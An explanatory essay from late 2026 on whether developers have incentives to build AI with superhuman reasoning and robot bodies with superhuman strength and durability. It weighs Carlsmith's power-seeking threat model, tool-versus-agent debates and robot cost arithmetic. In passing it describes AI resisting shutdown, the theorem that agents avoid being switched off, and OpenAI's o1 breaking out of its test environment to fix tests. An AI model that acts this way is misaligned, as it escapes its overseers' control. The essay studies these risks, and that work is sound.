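# Would developers build AI systems with superhuman reasoning, strength and durability?

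## What counts as superhuman and physically robust, and what exists at the end of 2026?

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe start from machines that think better than people. Some add bodies that are stronger and harder to damage than human ones. These arguments usually assume that somebody will build such machines, and focus on what happens afterwards. But a machine like that is a product, a weapon or a research project, and somebody has to decide to pay for it. That decision depends on how much the extra ability is worth to them, how much it costs, and what obstacles they face.

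A developer is a company, laboratory or state body that decides what an AI system or robot should be able to do. An incentive is a gain, or an avoided loss, that gives a developer reason to choose one design over another. A developer may still choose against an incentive. Carmakers, for example, would save money by leaving out airbags but install them anyway.

Superhuman capability means performing better than the best people at a stated task. Calling a machine "superhuman" without naming the task means very little, because even a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, though it is useless for most other tasks.

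Physical robustness is a machine's ability to keep working under load, impact, wear, heat, cold, water or damage. Strength, resistance to impact and weather, and durability are separate properties, each with its own cost, and a developer may want one without the others. Strength is the force a machine can exert or the load it can lift. Resistance to impact and weather determines whether it still works after a fall or in the rain. Durability is how many hours of use it survives before it fails or needs major repair. A navigation buoy, for example, lasts for years at sea but can't lift anything, while a drag-racing engine produces enormous power but needs a rebuild after a run of a few seconds.

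An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps toward a goal, with little human direction. Software that spends a day writing and testing a program is an agent, and so would be a robot that clears a building site without an operator. A powerful machine that acts only when a person operates it is a tool, but if an agent ran it, it would be closer to the systems described in catastrophe arguments.

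Whether developers would build superhuman, physically robust AI depends on whether anyone can build it, whether anyone would gain by building it, and whether that gain would be enough given cost, law, liability and rival designs. People who disagree are often answering different questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. For example, engineers in Beijing have built a robot that outruns every human sprinter, but BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) points out that a commercial humanoid may not need to run faster than a person. The current state of the technology bears mainly on the first question, and the answer is very different for AI reasoning and for robot bodies.

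### Reasoning

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Many regarded the hypothesis as the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

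The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities maintain the language and its main library of mathematics. Within a day, they had run the proof through several independent checkers and certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line".

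Few people expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve a further Millennium problem by the end of the year. (The Millennium problems are seven questions, each with a prize of $1 million.)

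In September, OpenAI, a rival company, had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October it disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). By late November, AI had helped solve hundreds of old open problems in about three months, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

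For the stated task of proving hard theorems, "superhuman" seems a fair description, with two qualifications. Alpöge worked with the model, so the Riemann proof is not the model's alone. Mathematicians are also still reading a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without any AI. If it holds up, a human has proved the hypothesis too, and the machine's advantage on that problem is more its speed than an ability to prove what humans can't. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, took a similar view of an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, which he thought combined ideas that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression was that the full Riemann proof worked quite differently.

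It is much less clear how far this ability extends beyond mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that settles the Riemann hypothesis does not generalise far past mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs suit these models unusually well because a checker can provide immediate feedback on whether an attempt has succeeded, which is not available for a lot of other valuable work.

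All of these results came from software that runs on racks of computers and produces text and code. None of the work required a body. Superhuman reasoning therefore already exists for some tasks without superhuman strength or durability, and developers who want more of it don't need to build robots.

### Bodies

The best public evidence on robot bodies comes from sport. In August 2026 Beijing held the second World Humanoid Robot Games, a five-day contest for humanoids, robots of roughly human shape. Organisers counted 2,056 robots from 16 countries in 51 events. The most successful runner was Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing developer X-Humanoid. Its chief rival, Lightning, from the smartphone maker Honor, had won a half-marathon in the city in April. Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) lists the track and jumping records alongside the previous year's, and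 WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported the half-marathon.

Measured results for factory robots are harder to find. The closest substitute is the specification that Boston Dynamics (2026), an American robot maker, published in January for the production version of Atlas, its electric humanoid for industrial work. The table includes these figures, marked as the maker's own.

| Machine | Task or property | Figure | For comparison | Basis |
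|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra | 100 metres | 8.64 s | 21.50 s for the same robot line in 2025; Usain Bolt, 9.58 s | Games result |
| Tiangong Ultra | 400 metres | 38.15 s | 1 min 28.03 s in 2025; human record 43.03 s | Games result |
| Tiangong Ultra | 1,500 metres | 2 min 21.64 s | 6 min 34.40 s in 2025; human record 3 min 26.00 s | Games result |
| Best robot at the Games | Standing high jump | 3.40 m | 0.96 m in 2025; human record 2.45 m, with a run-up | Games result |
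| Lightning | Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | Human record 57 min 20 s | Race result |
| Atlas | Lift | 50 kg | Winning barbell lift at the Games, 16 kg | Maker's specification |
| Atlas | Reach | 2.3 m | | Maker's specification |
| Atlas | Working temperature | −20 to 40 °C | | Maker's specification |

Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the centre behind Tiangong, attributed the year-on-year change to better hardware and software in People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). A year earlier, his team's joints produced a torque, or turning force, of 300 newton-metres. Stronger joints have since spread through the industry, along with lighter materials and batteries that release their energy faster. The rules required robots to run the flat races without human control, so the times reflect the robots' own balance and steering.

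They are still poor evidence of general athletic ability. Robots and people compete under different rules and conditions, as Global Times acknowledges, and the teams shape their machines for the event in ways that aren't possible for human sprinters. Honor's engineers lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 centimetres before the Games, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese robot Tiangong Ultra beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (2026).

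The sprinting robots could not stop by themselves after the finish line, so they ran at full speed into a padded wall and needed people to help them, BGR reports. Braking is hard because the robot has to shed a great deal of energy and keep rebalancing while it changes from one kind of movement to another. Researchers had managed this in simulation but not in a real sprinting robot, according to TechRadar's *Humanoid robots are breaking our world records at the Robot Games* (2026). Other competitors tripped and broke into pieces, and some caught fire. Boston 25 News' *2,000 humanoid robots take part in robot olympics* (2026) quotes Michael Milford, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, who described the machines as "capable in very specific and somewhat contrived events". A robot can beat Bolt over 100 metres and still leave the track on a stretcher, so speed at that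 level is almost no evidence of resistance to impact.

Strength lagged further behind. The Games held a weightlifting contest for the first time, and the winner lifted 16 kilograms, according to TechNode's *Chinese humanoid robot team wins first weightlifting title after lifting 16kg* (2026). EssentiallySports' *Wild Scenes as Robot Taken Out of Competition by Stretcher* (2026) reports that a rival picked up a 15-kilogram barbell, lurched forward and fell headfirst into the judges' table. Its motors evidently coped with the load, since the bar left the floor, but it lost its balance. In the tug-of-war, also a new formal event, a 39-kilogram robot won the lightweight class by holding the sideways stance that human teams use and adjusting its posture as the pull on the rope changed. Global Times' *Precision and power* (2026) puts the forces in that event at hundreds of newtons. One hundred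 newtons is about the weight of 10 kilograms, and a grown man pulls about as hard as these robots did.

Atlas is a more serious machine because Boston Dynamics sells it for work, but its published figures are mostly within the human range. Many people can lift 50 kilograms, and a strong weightlifter can lift several times that. People in suitable clothing work at −20 °C. Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, said most of the electric Atlas's joints were stronger than an elite athlete's, but joint strength is not the same as the load the whole robot can carry safely. Atlas would outdo people by working more continuously. It is meant to walk to a charging station when its power runs low, swap its own batteries and go back to work. Boston Dynamics also calls it extremely water-resistant. The announcement contains no figure for how many hours the robot runs before it needs major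 repair.

There is less public evidence for durability than for reasoning or strength. The half-marathon lasted under an hour, and the longer work-like events at the Games ran for 20 to 30 minutes. Both are far too short to test durability, because a working machine has to withstand thousands of hours of wear.

Two other machines from the autumn of 2026 often appear in discussions of superhuman robots, but the evidence for both comes from their makers' claims. In October, Unitree, a large Chinese robot maker, presented the H2-X as a humanoid to "serve and guard" its owner. In the launch video it leaps from a four-metre platform, disarms a knife-wielding attacker and lifts the front of a car off a trapped dummy. Free Press Journal notes that the rescue scenes use props, and that nobody outside the company can tell whether the robot acted on its own, followed a remote operator or replayed programmed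 moves. Unitree advertises about eight hours of battery life while standing, but has not confirmed how long the battery lasts under load.

The H2-X may also never reach the public. According to TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot*, getting it through the certification required for a consumer bodyguard would be nearly impossible, though an industrial or military version remains possible. If so, a company could be able to build such a robot and have customers for it, but still not sell it.

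Neo1, a humanoid robot from the Beijing company NeodraDynamics, is about 4 metres tall and weighs 1.2 tonnes. Hydraulic actuators, which push a piston with pressurised oil, drive 39 of its 41 joints, and the company states a combined payload of 500 kilograms for both arms. At least one developer, then, openly wants superhuman strength. Edwards (2026), in *Beijing company builds massive 13ft humanoid robot designed to tackle dangerous jobs*, quotes the founder, Yang Tao, as saying that robots should "surpass human physical limits" rather than copy the human form.

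New Atlas' *Monstrous 13-foot mecha craves the dangerous jobs humans avoid* reports that NeodraDynamics' Neo1 follows a set program from a remote computer, draws its power through a cable, cannot yet walk and has done no work on a real site. The company does not expect the full humanoid to work in industry and plans to mount the arms on a wheeled base instead.

A pair of powerful hydraulic arms on wheels sounds much like an excavator, and construction firms already hire machines with superhuman strength and great durability. Cranes and excavators have been far stronger than people for more than a century, and they work outdoors in mud and frost and last for years. But a trained person supplies all the judgement, and each machine does a narrow range of jobs. A machine that combined this strength with general competence would be new. It could work out what a site needs and then do it, including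 jobs its designers had not listed.

Developers have started to combine advanced reasoning models with robot bodies. Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have agreed to put DeepMind's foundation models into Atlas. (A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks.) A robot with a good network connection can also use a model running in a data centre. But handling objects is a long step from proving theorems, and experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese bots are faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) said in August that humanoids were still used mostly for demonstrations, performances and research. Robots from the Chinese company Galbot won the household event at the Games with a fully autonomous run of more than 20 minutes, but the company's founder, Wang He, told Global Times that their success rate may drop when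 they meet unfamiliar objects or surroundings.

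## Why would a developer want a machine that reasons better than people?

Software that reasons well can be sold without a robot, and it could do a wide range of work. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even the head of a large organisation could do the whole job remotely.

The case for reasoning better than a person's is less obvious, because for a lot of work it is enough to do as well as a competent person. A firm that wants its invoices matched to its orders will pay for software that does this more cheaply than a clerk, but it gains almost nothing if the software is also better at it than any clerk. Superhuman ability is worth paying for where buyers can already hire the best people. Drug companies already employ very good chemists, so a system that equals them saves some salaries, while one that finds a drug they all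 missed could be worth billions.

Human ability would also be an odd place for AI development to stop. The brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and uses neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computers have none of these limits, and their clocks run about ten million times faster than neurons fire. These comparisons come from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. The report also carefully examines what developers would gain from systems that surpass human ability.

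### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith is interested in systems with three properties, one of which is advanced capability. A system has this property if it outperforms the best humans on at least some tasks that bring real power to whoever does them very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. People do this when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also does it. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a program that writes a business plan on request, unless the program uses the plan to choose its own actions. This definition is a little wider than the usual sense of "agent", because it can include a system that only answers questions, if that system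 plans how to find the answers.

A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world covers power over people and things. It could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

Carlsmith uses these properties in an argument with six premises about the world by 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

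| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
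| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

These numbers multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith called them unstable and subjective, and in May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

He was more confident in the incentives premise than in any other except the last. Being certain of it would raise his total estimate only from 5.1% to 6.4%, which is 5.1% divided by the 0.8 probability he gave the premise. The premise matters mainly because most of the argument does not apply if it is false. Even then some risk would remain, since somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity.

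Carlsmith assumes that developers have strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general. He argues only that they would also have reason to add planning and strategic awareness, so the 80% covers less than it seems to. The distinction matters because a developer could in principle want a system with superhuman skill at chemistry that only answers questions about molecules.

He gives three reasons to expect more than that, and puts the most weight on usefulness. Many things people want done, such as bringing a product to market or running a series of experiments, involve choosing actions by their likely results in new situations with few chances for trial and error. Planning is a very general way of doing this. Strategic awareness helps because such work involves other people, and a system that doesn't understand who can approve, block or pay for something will do the work badly.

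Another reason is that developers lack training data for most useful tasks, so the cheapest way to automate a wide range of them may be to train one general planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it. Developers already train models on huge amounts of internet text, which makes the models likely to learn about their own situation. Carlsmith compares this to making tables when the only affordable wood is flammable. Manufacturers then have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants them to be flammable.

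The remaining reason is that a system trained to predict text might learn to plan as a by-product, because planning helps it predict. Its developers might not be able to tell that it had. The page *Aren't AIs just tools?* on If Anyone Builds It, a companion site to a book on AI risk, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. OpenAI had trained o1 to solve hard problems, so the example is better evidence that training a model to succeed produces initiative than that training it to predict text does.

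Nobody chooses a by-product, so it is not an incentive in the ordinary sense, but it still affects the developer's choice. A developer who prefers a passive system may find that a capable one is hard to keep passive.

Most of Carlsmith's remaining 20% is doubt about whether planning and awareness are needed. People have often been wrong when they predicted that a machine would need a human ability because humans use it for the same task. Before self-driving cars existed, one might have expected them to need a broad understanding of their surroundings, but the cars of 2021 had little of it. Collections of specialised systems might do most of the valuable work.

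### Advising and acting

Supply chains illustrate the value of planning fairly well. Suppose a supermarket chain's software spends half an hour collecting data, forecasting demand and recommending an order, and a manager then spends half an hour reading the recommendation and placing the order. If a much better model cuts the software's share to one minute, each decision takes 31 minutes instead of an hour. That is almost twice as fast, and further improvements to the software can't make the process more than twice as fast as it was originally. If the software places the order itself, the decision takes about a minute, which is about 60 times as fast as the original process.

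This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. The limit is 2 when *h* is one half and 10 when *h* is one tenth. As the software improves, the manager accounts for a larger share of the delay, so removing the manager speeds up the chain by a larger factor.

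Speed alone may not be worth much. A retail chain that signs a supply contract once a year loses nothing if a lawyer spends a day reading it. Speed is worth much more when decisions are urgent and depend on each other. Suppose a storm closes a port at two in the morning, with the chain's fruit still at sea. An agent could divert the shipment to another port, ask a haulier for lorries, learn that the haulier can carry only half the load, find a second haulier for the rest, and cancel Saturday's promotion in the shops that will run short. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so software that only advises would have to wake the manager for every step or produce a long, branching plan that would be out of date by morning.

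An agent can also run trials to learn what it doesn't know. If the chain doesn't know how reliable a new supplier is, the agent can place a small trial order and record how late it arrives. An adviser could recommend the same trial, but somebody would have to read the recommendation and act on it, so across thousands of products most of these trials would never happen.

The chain also takes on a new risk, because the agent could act on a bad forecast that a manager would have rejected and fill every warehouse with strawberries before anyone noticed. In a similar failure in 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour. A sensible chain would therefore let the agent handle small orders and leave very large ones to a person. The incentive to remove people is strongest for frequent decisions where mistakes do little damage, and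 weakest for rare decisions with high stakes.

The example gives developers a stronger reason to want planning than strategic awareness. A system that books lorries needs to know about ports and hauliers, but it has no obvious use for knowing what would happen if it resisted being switched off. Awareness of power becomes useful higher up the firm, for instance in negotiations where it matters which suppliers could survive without the chain's business. But developers are unlikely to train a separate model without that awareness to book lorries if the general one is already available.

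### What developers and their customers have done

The leading laboratories have said for years that they want systems of this kind. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes the company's goal as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a description close to Carlsmith's first two properties. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies are now focusing on general agents that plan and act across almost all the tasks humans can do. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a commercial explanation, which is that users want agents.

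What customers pay is better evidence than a company's stated ambitions, which may be meant to please investors. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. The figures show that a lot of people will pay for AI reasoning, but they don't establish how profitable it will be to supply.

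The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether AI agents can do paid work. Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. This increase weakens Carlsmith's worry that planning might not be very useful, because a freelance project usually takes many steps.

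Neither number is quite evidence of demand for superhuman reasoning. The index measures whether an agent matches a professional, and the best agent still fell short on more than half of the projects. Anthropic's customers may mostly be buying ordinary competence that is fast, cheap and available at any hour. The incentive to go further probably comes once several companies sell software that is as good as a professional. Customers will then choose between them on price or quality, and offering better quality will mean surpassing the professional.

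The potential financial reward is another reason. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would have a present value of about 10 quadrillion dollars, more than 80 times the world's annual economic output. No developer would capture more than a small part of this, and the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the distant future. But even if it is a thousand times too high, it would justify spending trillions. Besides money, Bengio and colleagues mention national security, the desire for power, utopian ideals, and people's tendency to believe that whatever they are already doing is good.

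### Could a safer kind of system earn the same money?

Few critics deny that someone would gain from superhuman reasoning. More often, they propose getting most of the benefit from a system that isn't an agent.

The best-known proposal is tool AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on AI risk. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he complained that the institute took it for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he does but only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. He can ignore a route he dislikes, and the program has no reason to trick him.

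Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one line in a set of instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can always leave out the action. He thought a tool with general intelligence would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

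The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools will lose to agents in two ways. One is economic and follows the argument from Amdahl's law. In "advanced chess", for example, a person and a computer play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to check for blunders, but later the humans mainly picked from the machine's suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Once the humans' job had shrunk to preparing openings, keeping a person in charge of the moves made the team worse.

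Chess is an easy case for this argument because the rules are fixed and losing a game does little harm. In a business, the person may also be there to take responsibility or to notice that the software is pursuing the wrong goal, a problem that never arises in chess.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can take actions such as deciding which data to collect, how long to think about a problem, and when to look something up. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool: an agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can do everything a tool does and sometimes more. Gwern acknowledges that the proof requires the agent to have learned when not to act. That is a large assumption, and it is the one that worries people who prefer tools.

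However, the claim about intelligence seems right for hard problems. Software probably could not help produce a proof of 17 million lines without splitting the work into parts and deciding what to try next. The result was still only text, which other people could check with a computer. So a developer can want a system that plans extensively and still let it do nothing in the world except give an answer. Karnofsky had something close to this in mind, although he expected the system's inner workings to be more transparent.

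A tool of this kind is unstable as a product because a customer can easily turn it into an agent by asking for the best next action, carrying it out automatically, reporting what happened, and asking again. The post *Tools want to become agents* describes a related problem. When a person asks a tool for the most effective plan using the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let the AI run things.

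Karnofsky never claimed that everybody would settle for tools. He considered the objection that people would build agents to gain power quickly, and answered that security measures should be used to stop them, which accepts that the incentive exists. Karnofsky (2016) moved further from his original position in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, explaining that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might be why experts were unconcerned about AI risk, and that talking to them had changed his view. He had joined Anthropic by the time the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him about the arrival of advanced AI.

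Eric Drexler's proposal comes closer to denying the incentive. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggested that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task. A translation system, for example, needs very broad knowledge, but its job ends once it has turned one text into another. Giving it lasting goals about the state of the world would gain nothing. Drexler thought that a large enough collection of such services, including services that develop new services, could do everything people want from a general superintelligence. Agents would be one product among others, and progress would not depend on them.

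If that is correct, a developer can earn the money without building the dangerous kind of system. But somebody has to join the services together. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's strategic planning with separate systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks. No single system runs the company, but together they form an agent that plans and acts toward a goal, using a broad understanding of the world.

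Such an agent may still be safer than a single large model, because people can inspect what passes between the parts or do some of the steps themselves. But each human step slows the system down, which brings back the supermarket's problem with its manager. Drexler doesn't dismiss worries about agents. The post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

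Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors acknowledge the incentive most explicitly. They describe companies and countries racing to build agents for profit and military advantage, consider this reckless, and propose an alternative called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked whether a compound will shrink a tumour, the system would give a probability based on how well the theories that predict this fit the evidence, and it would have no goal that depended on the answer.

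Several design choices are meant to keep the system from influencing what it predicts. Developers would fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. The system could also make its forecasts about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so that it can't make a forecast come true by announcing it. Otherwise, a prediction about an election, for example, could change how people vote.

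Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to speed up research in areas like medicine, including by helping to design experiments. A company that wants to discover drugs could use it instead of an agent. A supermarket that needs fruit moved at night could not, and they don't claim otherwise. For such cases, they suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. An agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action causes harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a limit that people have set.

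Using Scientist AI as a guardrail would probably increase the incentive to build agents. A reliable guardrail makes an agent less likely to cause an expensive disaster, so more firms would be willing to use one. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff if the guardrail works. The paper also acknowledges that a bad actor could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do and feeding back the results, a weakness it shares with tools. The paper expresses the hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits for agents if most of the benefits are available without them.

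### Is the gain smaller than it looks?

A critic who disputes this incentive would have to show that superhuman agents are worth little, at least to anyone who could build them. Thorstad (2024) mentions this possible objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, citing Cremer and Kemp, but doesn't pursue it.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the whole building around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can do much better than people at some important tasks. Forecasting political events, for example, is hard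 mainly because the world is unpredictable, and a cleverer forecaster can't change that. They expect people to stay in control, partly because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be good business, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

More intelligence does not always bring more money, because some fields leave little room to improve on the best people. Mathematics turned out to have a lot of room, and chip design or drug discovery may too. A developer needs only a few such fields to justify the cost of a superhuman system.

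Slow adoption delays the gain and makes it less certain but doesn't remove it, and a twelvefold rise in one company's revenue within a year suggests that some customers are adopting quickly. The argument about supervision is stronger. An agent that falls below professional standard on most projects needs somebody to check its work, so for now customers have good reason to want machines that people can correct. That reason weakens as the error rate falls, and at some point the supervisor's salary costs more than the mistakes it prevents. *AI as Normal Technology* is therefore partly a forecast about how reliable agents will become, and it could be right for hospitals but wrong for software.

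### Thorstad's challenge to power-seeking

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) sets out Carlsmith's six premises and does not dispute the one about incentives. He argues against the later claims that safe agents are much harder to build and that unsafe ones will seek power over humans. Both claims usually depend on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so that agents with very different goals will all try to get it.

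Thorstad thinks this conflates claims of very different strength. Power may help an agent achieve its goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, still less that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI agents will have almost no such scruples.

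He also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which many people cite as proof that agents tend to seek power. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and *V*\* is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the different rewards the agent might have. Roughly, a state has more power if an agent starting there can expect to do well whatever its rewards turn out to be.

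Turner and colleagues proved that a state which leaves more options open has at least as much power for most sets of rewards. "Most" means that, among all the ways to rearrange the rewards between states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. An agent that is switched off can never leave that state, so most arrangements favour avoiding it.

Thorstad replies by changing the model slightly. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. Dreamland offers so many options that, by the same theorem, most agents should go there and stay. Either the danger is easy to fix by offering agents a Dreamland, or counting options is a bad way to predict what an agent will do. Thorstad finds the second more plausible. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's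 values would make that person a robber, but this doesn't mean the person only narrowly avoided becoming one, because parents and teachers didn't pick those values at random. Developers don't pick an AI's values at random either.

This seems like a good objection to the theorem as a prediction about real systems. Thorstad's evidence that training will give agents good values is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and explained why. A sensible answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent does halfway through a long task, when a shortcut is available and nobody is asking about ethics.

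Thorstad's argument would strengthen a developer's incentive to build systems with planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith lists the danger of these capabilities among the reasons developers might choose other kinds of system. A developer persuaded by Thorstad would see less need for that caution, and would have one fewer reason to sell an adviser when customers are asking for an agent.

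## When does extra strength or durability pay for itself?

A developer can sell copies of a trained model to a million customers without the copies wearing out, but a robot maker has to build a new body for each customer, and every body wears with use. So a developer has a commercial reason to make robots stronger or longer-lasting only if buyers will pay more for the improvement than it adds to the cost of each unit. Extra strength lets a robot do more kinds of task, and extra durability lets it do the same task for more hours before it wears out.

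### The cost of a robot-hour

A firm can compare a robot with a worker by what each costs per hour. For the robot,

cost per hour = *P*/*L* + *e* + *m*

where *P* is the price, *L* is the working life in hours, *e* is the cost of energy per hour and *m* is the cost of maintenance per hour.

Unitree lists its H2, a humanoid robot about as tall as a man, at $29,900 before taxes and shipping, according to eWeek's *Unitree H2*. Its capital cost, *P*/*L*, is about $60 an hour if it lasts 500 hours (about three weeks of running day and night) and about $1.66 an hour if it lasts 18,000 hours (about three years at 16 hours a day). Both lifetimes are illustrative.

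An American warehouse worker earns roughly $20 an hour, and the US federal minimum wage is $7.25. The two robots are equally strong and intelligent, but the short-lived one costs three times as much per hour as the warehouse worker, while the long-lived one costs less than a quarter of the minimum wage.

The real cost is higher than this, though energy is a small part of it. The H2 runs for about three hours on a charge, so if its battery holds around one kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about five cents an hour. The purchase price matters more. According to Unitree's Central European distributor, $29,900 is the price in China, without import costs (Robohorizon, *Unitree H2 is $29.9K, but Read the Fine Print*, 2025). One reseller asks $39,900 and offers an eight-month warranty (American Satellite, *Unitree H2 Humanoid Robot (Coming Soon)*). A robot used 40 hours a week would run for about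 1,400 hours in eight months, so if it failed as the warranty ended, the buyer would have paid between $28 and $29 per hour of use.

A factory-ready robot costs even more. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* cites a study by the consultancy Nexery that puts one complete humanoid system at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, or very roughly $100,000 to $230,000. Spread over 18,000 hours, that is about $6 to $13 an hour.

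The comparison with wages also assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. UBTech, a Chinese maker of factory humanoids, admits that its Walker S2 achieves only 30 to 50% of a human worker's productivity, as Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, reports. Suppose a worker costs *w* an hour, the robot does a share *q* of the worker's output, and its running costs are *r* an hour. Each hour of robot work then saves *qw* − *r*, and the robot pays for itself only if it lasts at least

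*L*\* = *P* / (*qw* − *r*).

The table gives this break-even life for a robot bought at the H2's list price, with running costs guessed at $2 an hour. The $7 wage illustrates a country where factory labour is much cheaper than in the United States.

| Robot's output compared with a worker's | Hours needed if a worker costs $20 an hour | Hours needed if a worker costs $7 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5,000 | 37,000 |
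| 80% | 2,100 | 8,300 |
| 100% | 1,700 | 6,000 |

The incentive to make robots more durable is therefore strong at first. A robot that lasts 500 hours loses money in every case in the table, while a maker that could extend its life to 5,000 hours could sell it to American warehouses. Chinese customers, who account for more than 85% of world demand according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, would often need it to last longer than 5,000 hours.

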